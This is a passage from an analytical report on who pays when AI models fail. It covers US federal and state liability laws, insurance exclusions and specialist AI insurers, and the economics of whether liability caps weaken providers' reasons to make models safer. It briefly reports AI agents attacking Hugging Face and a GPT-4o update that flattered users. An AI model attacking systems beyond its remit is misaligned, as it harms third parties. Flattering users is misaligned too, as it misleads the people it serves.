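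The reply is that a doctor can correct a note but cannot repair the model. Nor can a doctor use the average error rate in a model card to identify which notes are wrong. If a doctor sees twenty patients a day and a thorough check of each note takes three minutes, checking takes up the hour that the hospital bought the product to save.

Durbin and Hawley base their case for developer liability on the developer's choices. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act One Pager* argues that holding companies accountable for those choices gives them a reason to build safe systems, without the government prescribing how. The developer chooses the training data and the tests, and can protect every hospital that uses the model with one repair.

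A developer could object that it cannot control how thousands of hospitals use its product, and that it would have to charge all of them for the mistakes of the careless ones. Some small companies might leave medicine. The bill partly meets this objection by making deployers liable for intentional misuse, but it has no equivalent rule for carelessness. A careless hospital would still face malpractice claims, while a bank that never tested its lending model might escape liability more easily.

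Lummis's argument works best for deployment-level failures, and Durbin and Hawley's for model-level ones. The RISE Act would still give the same immunity for both, because immunity would depend on who was using the product and not on what went wrong. The AI LEAD Act follows the distinction more closely, since liability would depend on whether the product was defective.

### California's AB 316

California has passed a much narrower law, AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

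AB 316 preserves defendants' other defences, including that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A hospital could not defend itself by arguing that the software invented the drug by itself, but it could argue that Nabla should have prevented the error, and Nabla could blame the doctor. The law therefore leaves the loss with the companies and people involved but does not decide how they should divide it.

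Its effect may also be smaller than it sounds. A company can no longer argue in its defence that its AI agent acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The two defences are legally distinct but would often rest on the same evidence.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado tried to divide duties between AI developers and deployers before any harm occurred. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls the state's May 2024 act the first comprehensive state AI law. The act would have required both to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination when AI influenced important decisions, including those on loans, insurance and health care.

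Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged it on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's case could still delay the new law.

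The replacement drops the duty of care and the requirement for deployers to run risk management programmes, a change EPIC criticises in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. It relies mainly on notices, documentation and a right to human review instead. But unlike the 2024 act, it includes rules on who pays (Holland & Knight, 2026). If an automated decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, the developer and deployer are each liable for their share of the fault. The law does not create joint and several liability, which would let a victim collect the whole sum from either company.

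Suppose the lender's model had discriminated against applicants in Colorado, the applicants were owed $45 million, and a court assigned 60% of the fault to the model provider. The provider would owe $27 million and the lender $18 million. The lender would not have to pay the provider's share first and then try to recover it under a contract that caps recovery at $3 million.

The provider also could not use an indemnity to make the lender pay the $27 million. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* quotes the clause that voids any term protecting a developer or deployer from liability for its "own acts or omissions" in such cases. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes the ban as covering liability that arises "solely" from a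 company's own actions, but the quoted clause does not include that word. The difference matters because both companies will often share the fault.

However, a developer is liable under the Colorado law only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A lender that ignored OpenAI's ban on credit decisions without human review could therefore bear the full $45 million.

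The new law will have little effect on hospitals because it exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees and, except as employers, organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It gives nobody a new right to sue. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. In October, banking and technology groups asked him to revise his draft rules, partly because they would have so little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

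### What Congress might override

Several federal proposals would preempt, or override, state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

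That wording would probably leave in place most of the law an injured patient relies on, since malpractice, negligence and product liability do not target AI. AB 316 should also have a good chance of surviving, because it applies equally to companies that only use AI. Colorado's law mainly concerns decisions about consumers, but a developer could challenge its documentation duties as rules on AI development.

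A more ambitious Senate draft from September would create a federal duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care would help a patient or borrower only if they could sue for a breach. If only the government could enforce the duty, people in Colorado might lose their state's rules on sharing fault and get no claim in exchange. Californians would lose less if AB 316 were overridden, since courts would probably be sceptical of a defence that blames the software even without that law.

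Other lawmakers want to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. In October, a House Democrat released a draft bill to do this, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, including those of California and Colorado, asked Congress to regulate AI developers without overriding state law. They warned that unchecked development could threaten the financial system, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their warning with the approach of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

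The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists five demands from a coalition of attorneys general, including federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents and full authority for states to enforce federal protections. The attorneys general want developers to answer to governments for unsafe models, but none of their demands concerns how a developer and a bank should divide the loss when a model fails.

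## Liability insurance for AI failures

A bank, insurer or hospital that cannot recover a loss from its suppliers may still be able to claim it from its own insurer. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered an AI failure if it caused a kind of loss they already insured. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. A few specialists sell separate AI cover, but none of their reported limits reaches the lender's $60 million.

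### Which existing policies might pay

| Policy | What it normally covers | Main gap when a deployer's AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation | A refused loan is none of these, and hospital policies usually leave out medical care |
| Professional liability (errors and omissions, or E&O) | Losses caused by mistakes in a company's services | Often excludes penalties and discrimination claims |
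| Medical malpractice | Injuries from careless treatment | The limit may be too low |
| Cyber | Break-ins, data breaches and ransomware | The model gave wrong answers without any break-in |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against a company's managers | Does not normally pay the company's redress to customers |
| Technology E&O | Failures of technology that the policyholder sells | Protects the integrator, not the deployer |

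The hospital that settled for $6 million over the invented blood thinner is in the best position to claim on insurance. The patient complained of careless treatment, which malpractice insurance covers whatever tools the doctor used. But many American doctors' policies pay at most $1 million per claim, so the hospital's own policy would have to cover most of the settlement.

The lender's professional liability policy might cover the redress but probably not the penalties. If shareholders sued its managers, its directors and officers (D&O) policy could help. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks D&O policies may also cover claims that a company overstated what its AI could do. An insurance company that wrongly refused claims could expect less from its own cover, because professional policies generally do not reimburse benefits the company already owed.

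Nabla could fall between two policies. Technology E&O often excludes bodily injury, and general liability insurers can now exclude generative AI.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 90 of the 112 combinations were classed as "excluded". That total overstates the gap, since nobody expects every type of policy to cover every risk. The more important finding is that some of the risks had no cover under any policy.

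### The exclusions introduced for 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers start from. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate form that covers a company's products and finished work.

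The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which courts often read as requiring only a loose causal connection. ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An insurer might argue that a credit score is a "response", and that the exclusions therefore cover much older kinds of model.

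W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a much wider exclusion for directors and officers (D&O), errors and omissions (E&O) and fiduciary liability policies. According to Policyholder Pulse, a blog for insurance buyers, the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI and to claims over a company's statements about AI. The blog also reports that Berkley's definition of AI starts from "any machine-based system". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion also applies to claims over failing to notice AI-made content from someone else.

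Berkley's wording is more dangerous for the lender than ISO's because it applies to the professional policy the lender would depend on. An applicant would only have to allege that a model had refused the loan for the exclusion to apply. ISO's forms would hardly affect the lender, whose general liability policy would not have paid anyway, but they could remove the cover that a company like Nabla needs when a patient is hurt.

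It is harder to say how many institutions have these exclusions. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use ISO's forms or their own versions by April, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. That title overstates the evidence, which is a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, of 4,078 filing records up to 31 July, 2,369 of them in force (Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). These are state-level records, so one insurer filing in 49 states could account for 49 of them. A filing also only lets an insurer use an exclusion and doesn't show that any policy includes it.

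State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, but AIG told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. In July the Verisk vice president who helped write ISO's forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. A bank therefore has to read its own policy at each renewal, especially if it uses AI agents, because ISO is also drafting exclusions for agentic AI.

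### Why insurers fear a model-level failure

Insurers say their main worry is that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

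An insurer needs far more money available to pay claims if a fault in one AI model could hit all its customers at once. Suppose it covers a hundred lenders, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $60 million. It will pay $60 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, $240 million would be enough to pay every claim in all but about one year in 300. If all the lenders use one model and the only risk is a fault in that model, they all have their losses in the same year. The average is still $60 million a year, but the insurer needs $6 billion in a year when the model fails.

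Some insurers cover deployment-level failures but exclude model-level ones. Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not events that could cause "widespread" losses at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. The exclusion is sensible for Chubb, but it removes cover for the failures a bank is least able to prevent.

### What specialist insurers sell

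| Seller | What triggers payment | Typical buyer | Reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The model misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | AI developers, and companies running their own AI | Not reported |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs or regulatory violations | Deployers and AI vendors | $25 million |
| Testudo | A lawsuit over the customer's use of generative AI | Mid-sized and large deployers | $9.25 million |
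| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses from failures of AI agents | Companies that sell agents, such as the voice company ElevenLabs | $50 million |

Armilla and Testudo arrange policies on behalf of other insurers, many of them in the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla's backers include Chaucer and Axis Capital. According to Atrium's announcement, Testudo's limit rose to its current level when the insurers Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in backing it.

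Munich Re's policy is the most unusual, because it can pay without a lawsuit. The lender could agree with the insurer on a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, measured on a set of past applications, and claim if the model exceeded it. Munich Re has already insured an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But the policy would help only if the lender had chosen a test that could detect the fault. A policy that measured only defaults on approved loans would have missed it.

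Testudo's policy covers discrimination suits, according to National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, so it suits the lender better in that respect. But its full limit would cover only about 15% of the loss. The policy is also "claims-made", which means it covers claims made while it is in force. If the lender let it lapse and the applicants sued a year later, it would normally pay nothing.

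The sellers also differ in what they check. Armilla requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and auditors test a company's product against it. These checks are easier when the customer built the product, so an integrator such as FIS may get cover more easily than a bank that uses its agent. An endorsement that AXA XL launched in 2024 covers companies with their own generative models but not those using a third party's service such as ChatGPT. Mosaic, which insures AI-enhanced software, has declined to cover any risks from large language models.

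Model providers buy insurance too, but not nearly enough to cover a fault that affects every customer. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. If a hundred lenders each recovered $3 million under a liability cap, their claims would use up the full amount. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its parent, but the parent's money would still be at risk.

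A deployer's insurance doesn't normally shift the loss to the provider either. An insurer that pays the lender can then claim against the provider, but only to the extent that the lender could have. It could pay the lender $50 million and recover at most $3 million from the provider.

### The 978% rise in lawsuits

Articles about AI insurance often report that AI lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. The figure became well known through *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* (Hill and Pocock, March 2026), a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Testudo. Testudo supplied the data. In January 2026, Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025* had already cited the company as the source for that increase. Because Testudo sells insurance against these lawsuits, the numbers behind the percentage are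 worth examining.

Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports just over 700 generative AI lawsuits from 2020 to 2025, with growth of 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. It gives no yearly counts, but if the percentages compare new lawsuits in each year, the figures imply roughly 30 to 35 in 2021, 150 in 2024 and 350 in 2025. CSIS instead describes the 978% as growth in the cumulative total, which would make the starting total about 65.

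Other counts differ widely because they include different cases. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) cites a count of 22 federal cases in 2024 and 94 in 2025. Wolfe Research estimated about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits in 2025. All of them show a steep rise, so the trend is probably real.

The count is still a poor measure of the risk to a bank or hospital. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the lawsuits, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and misuse of personal data 10.2%. Many of these concern how companies build AI rather than wrong answers from a deployer's model. The number of companies using generative AI also grew sharply after 2021, so the risk to each one may have risen much less than 978%, or even fallen.

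### Whether premiums could reward safer models

Car insurers charge less for some models than others, and they fund crash tests that influence how manufacturers design cars. An AI insurer could do something similar if it could tell which AI models were safer. None of the specialist insurers appears to publish a price that depends on the foundation model. Munich Re and Armilla come closest because they assess each system they insure, but their assessments combine the model's quality with the customer's settings and supervision.

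To separate the two, an insurer would need to know which model and version each customer uses, what they use it for, how often it makes mistakes in that use and how often staff correct them. It would also need to know when the model is updated and how many of its other customers depend on the same provider. Most insurers lack even basic information of this kind. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and concluded that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI". Some insurers, such as Beazley, now ask about AI governance before they offer cover.

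The provider holds much of the information insurers need to price the risk of an AI failure. In June, Gallagher Re found that developers had not designed current model evaluations for insurers' purposes (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Without independent access to the models, insurers may charge everyone more to cover the uncertainty, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. A provider that made its model safer would then see no reduction in premiums.

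Data on losses are also limited. Stanford's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, but many incidents never lead to an insurance claim. CSIS illustrates the range of losses with Air Canada's C$812, a $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Only Air Canada's loss resembles one caused by a deployer's model giving a wrong answer. Criminals used a deepfake to deceive Arup's staff, and Anthropic's case concerned the books it had used for training.

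Insurers would take too long to learn from claims which models are safer. Suppose a hundred lenders use one model and each have a 1% chance of a large loss in any year, while another hundred use a model that halves that chance. Even if the losses were independent, an insurer would need about 45 years of claims to have an 80% chance of telling the models apart. If each fault hit all of a model's users together, the insurer would need thousands of years. Providers replace their models every year or two, so insurers would have to rely on testing, perhaps by paying for a shared laboratory as car insurers did.

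If the tests were good enough, the reward for a safer model could be large enough to matter. Halving a 1% chance of a $60 million loss saves $300,000 a year on average, so the lender could pay a safer provider up to that much more, which is a tenth of what it pays for the model. But if the insurance covers only $9.25 million, the insurer saves about $46,000 a year. Even if the insurer passed on all of that saving, the lender would be unlikely to choose a model because of it.

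Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and a strict insurer would have lost customers to a lenient one, so they required little of customers and enforced those requirements inconsistently. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. CSIS adds that governments should license independent organisations to check AI systems. Both measures would help insurers compare models, provided the reports named the model and version involved.

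## Whether the split weakens the provider's reason to align its models

A model provider that pays for only a small part of the harm its model causes has less reason to prevent that harm. Economists who study accident law describe this with a simple formula. The provider chooses its yearly spending on safety, *x*, to make this total as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *s* × *H*

Here *H* is the harm if the model fails, *p*(*x*) is the yearly probability of failure, which falls as safety spending *x* rises, and *s* is the share of the harm that the provider pays for. Safety spending includes testing, repairs and alignment (making a model do what its developers and users intend).

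If *s* is 1, the provider keeps spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. If *s* is 0.05, it stops once another dollar would prevent less than $20 of expected harm, so it skips many repairs that would prevent more harm than they cost.

### A fix that liability does not pay for

In the earlier example, 100 identical lenders would together lose $6 billion if their shared model failed. A fix costing the provider $20 million a year would cut the yearly probability of failure from 2% to 0.5%.

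The fix costs $20 million a year and reduces expected losses by $90 million a year (1.5% of $6 billion). But the usual cap limits the provider's liability to $300 million, so the fix reduces its expected liability by only $4.5 million a year (1.5% of $300 million). Counting liability alone, the provider would lose $15.5 million a year by making the fix.

The fix would pay for itself if the provider bore at least 22% of the loss. Reaching that share would require a cap of about $13.3 million per lender, or nearly four and a half years' fees. One of the two federal bills would move the provider's share towards zero, and the other would raise it, probably to well above 5%.

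Even $4.5 million overstates what the provider would save, because a lender has to prove a breach before it recovers anything. If only three in ten lenders could prove one, the provider would save $1.35 million.

The formula also leaves out harm that nobody pays for. An applicant who never learns that the refusal was a mistake gets no compensation from the lender or the provider. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that deployers check their AI systems too little when they bear only a fraction of the harm.

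### Whether informed buyers would pay for safety

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain without cost, they will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is legally liable. The lenders have a strong reason to bargain, because each bears $57 million of its own loss. The fix would save each lender $855,000 a year on average, and its share of the cost would be $200,000. The provider could make the fix and raise its price from $3 million to $3.3 million, and everyone would gain.

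*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this question for a provider that sells one model to several competing firms. Only the firms pay for accidents. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over that firm's fee. The firms do further safety training and compete for customers.

In Tsoy's model, the provider still has a reason to invest in safety when the firms using its product are liable, because a safer product saves them money and the provider can take part of that saving in higher fees. Tsoy reports that making the provider liable has similar results, much as Coase would have predicted. But the provider may spend too little, since it bears the whole cost of its investment and gets only part of the benefit.

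The fix would save the 100 lenders $85.5 million a year beyond what the provider saves in liability. The provider would profit from the fix if it could capture about 18% of that through higher prices. A provider with few competitors could plausibly do so, which is a serious objection to the claim that liability caps leave providers with no reason to align their models.

The objection depends on the lenders knowing what they are buying. The firms in Tsoy's model know how much the provider has invested, but a real lender would mostly have to take the provider's word for it. Over a three-year contract, the unrepaired model has a 94% chance of never failing and the repaired one a 98.5% chance, so a lender that paid for a fix the provider never made would probably not find out. Insurers' premiums do not yet appear to reflect such differences in reliability.

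Each lender would also prefer the other 99 to pay, because a repair to a shared model protects them all. Tsoy likewise finds that the firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to invest more, but do not do so when they negotiate separately. A consortium of the kind that American bank regulators have proposed to recognise could help with both problems.

### Reputation and lost customers

The provider would also lose business after a failure. Suppose half the lenders left and the provider lost $75 million a year in profit for five years. Reducing the chance of that loss by 1.5 percentage points is worth about $5.6 million a year. Together with the saving in liability, this covers about half the cost of the fix.

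A wider loss of trust could cover the rest. The fix would pay for itself if a failure cost the provider a little over $1 billion in lost profit, about 3.4% of annual revenue for a provider with sales of $30 billion. The loss could easily be that large if hospitals and insurers also left after reading about the lenders. A provider can respond quickly to a fault that its users notice. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, without a court order.

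Customers will leave a provider over a model's failure only if they learn about the failure and blame the right company. Private arbitration and confidential settlements make both less likely, and a bank that bought its product from an integrator may blame the integrator. Switching makes sense only if another provider's model would do better, and different models often make the same mistakes.

### How often different models fail together

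*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

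Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because almost any model will choose certain plausible wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. On their scale, 0 means no more shared error than chance, and 1 means that two models always fail together with the same answer. Pairs whose writing had the most similar structure averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Models therefore share faults, but a bank gets some protection from using a second, quite different model.

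It is rarer for every model to fail at once, but this happens more often than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the roughly 2% expected from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of those problems.

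Letting several models vote may not protect a lender from errors the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models failed on the same question, they usually chose the same wrong answer. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so disagreement between models could still help a lender decide which loan files to send to a person.

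Running one model several times helps much less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mistakes vary more from person to person. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

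When models share errors, applying elsewhere may not help a refused borrower. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if each employer had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the number wrongly excluded.

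Shared errors also help a provider in court. Judges often compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry, and a provider whose competitors' models have the same fault can argue that it was as careful as anyone else. None of these studies tested loan decisions, however, so it is unknown how much the errors of lending models overlap.

### When both sides can prevent the loss

Making the provider pay for everything would create a different problem, because the lenders can prevent some of the loss too. Suppose each lender could spend $100,000 a year running saved applications through every new version of the model, and that this would catch the fault early enough to halve its loss. The expected yearly costs for the provider and all 100 lenders together would be:

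| Who acts | Expected losses | Cost of the fix and tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $120 million | $0 | $120 million |
| Lenders test | $60 million | $10 million | $70 million |
| Provider makes the fix | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Both | $15 million | $30 million | $45 million |

Under the usual cap, the lenders bear nearly all of the loss, so they test and the provider does nothing, at a total cost of $70 million. If the provider were liable for everything, it would make the fix, but the lenders would have no financial reason to test, and the total cost would be $50 million. Full liability for the provider is better in this example, but neither arrangement achieves the best result.

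A fixed percentage split also cannot get both the provider to make the fix and the lenders to run their tests, because the minimum shares they would have to bear add up to 111% of the loss. If the lenders were testing, the provider would make the fix only if it bore at least 44% of the loss. If the provider made the fix, the lenders would test only if they bore at least 67%.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) describes the general version of this problem. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If a manufacturer and a user can both prevent accidents and each bears part of the loss, each pays the full cost of its own care but gets only part of the benefit, so both take too little care.

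A court can do better by considering what each party did. If the provider had to pay for the whole loss except what a reasonable test would have prevented, the lenders would test and the provider would still make the fix. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed that rules like this, which hold victims responsible for their own carelessness, can give both sides the right incentive. But the court must know what a reasonable test would have found, which is hard to establish for a foundation model.

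*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to AI supply chains. It recommends placing liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and warns that any party left with no liability will invest too little. For the failures discussed so far, the cheaper prevention would probably be as follows:

| Failure | Who can prevent it more cheaply | Why |
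|---|---|---|
| Training makes the model flatter its users | Provider | One repair protects every deployer |
| A transcription model invents a drug | Provider or integrator | A doctor can correct only one note at a time |
| A new version refuses too many of one lender's applicants | Provider and lender together | The provider controls the timing, and the lender has the past applications |
| The lender's instructions omit an important rule | Lender or integrator | The provider did not write them |
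| Staff approve drafts without reading them | Deployer | It sets their workload and can check their work |

Liability also has little effect on a company that cannot pay, a problem Shavell analysed in 1986. If the provider owed the lenders $6 billion but had only $1 billion in assets and insurance, it could lose no more than $1 billion. The fix would then save it $15 million a year, less than the fix costs. The largest providers could probably pay enough for liability to matter, but a small integrator might go bankrupt.

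### What happened when aircraft makers lost their liability

Small aircraft in the United States offer a rare test of how users respond when a manufacturer stops being liable. In 1994, Congress barred product liability claims against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was more than 18 years old. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from owners and pilots.

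Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the law, controlling for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture. The probability of an accident fell by about 11% for planes that had lost their cover, and by nearly the same amount for planes that turned 18 in the years after the law. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 also showed a fall, but it was not statistically significant. In a 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok gave the published study's estimate as 13.6%.

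Owners seem to have avoided the most dangerous flying. Hours flown at night fell by about two-thirds, and the share of planes in active use fell by about 5%.

This is good evidence that users take more care when they cannot sue the manufacturer. It doesn't show whether liability had led manufacturers to design safer planes, because the study was set up to hold the design fixed. Pilots also risk their own lives regardless of the law. A lender that skips a test mostly puts its applicants at risk, so its care may depend on liability more than a pilot's does.

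*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008), another study of the same industry, found that heavy liability for manufacturers can make users less safe by making new products too expensive. It reports that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Sales of new planes fell by 90%, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% from 1981 to 2000. Higher liability for AI providers could similarly keep hospitals on older models, though probably not for long, because providers retire old versions within a year or two.

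### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

A provider could also respond to liability by leaving a risky market rather than making its product safer. DuPont left such a market in the 1990s. It had supplied a polymer to Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, whose implants began to break apart inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead.

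*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses over implants that each contained about five cents' worth of its material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. It stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and about 60% of suppliers surveyed said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

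Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. The published version of their study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), also found that the lawsuits had no significant effect on the polymer makers' own innovation. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

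Like DuPont with its polymers, a foundation model provider sells the same product to many industries and may earn little from the riskiest ones. A provider that charges a clinic $50,000 a year might well prefer losing the clinic to accepting unlimited liability for harm to its patients.

The 100 lenders are a better market for the provider than jaw implants were for DuPont, whose legal costs were thousands of times what it had earned from the implants. The lenders pay the provider $300 million a year, and full liability would cost it $50 million a year, including the fix. The provider could cover this cost by charging each lender $500,000 more a year.

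DuPont was also sued over another company's design, and it had no simple way to make jaw implants safer. An AI provider would be in the same position if patients could sue it over a hospital's own settings, but not if they sued over a fault in the model, which it could repair. The implant study is therefore a strong argument against making providers liable for deployment-level failures, and a weaker one against liability for model-level failures.

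Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits led medical device companies to introduce fewer new products in the affected categories, but did not reduce their patenting. Patents measure innovation rather than safety, and fewer new implants meant that some patients missed a useful device and others avoided a dangerous one. Earlier research that Galasso and Luo cite found that, on average, companies facing more liability spent more on research, partly to make safer products.

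### How weak rules for deployers could backfire

Supervisors in the United States and Canada have mostly put duties on the bank or insurer that uses a model. In theory, such rules can make the final product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use. They act in this order:

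1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The general-purpose company pays to bring the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist pays to raise the safety further.
5. The companies sell the product, which earns more the safer it is, and divide the revenue.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

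Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current level of 0.5. The general-purpose company can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a profit of 0.04. The general-purpose company earns 0.2, more than before, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Without the rule, the general-purpose company would have lost more revenue by leaving out safety. The specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, so any safety the general-purpose company left out would have reduced the revenue they shared. The rule guarantees a certain level of safety whatever the general-purpose company does.

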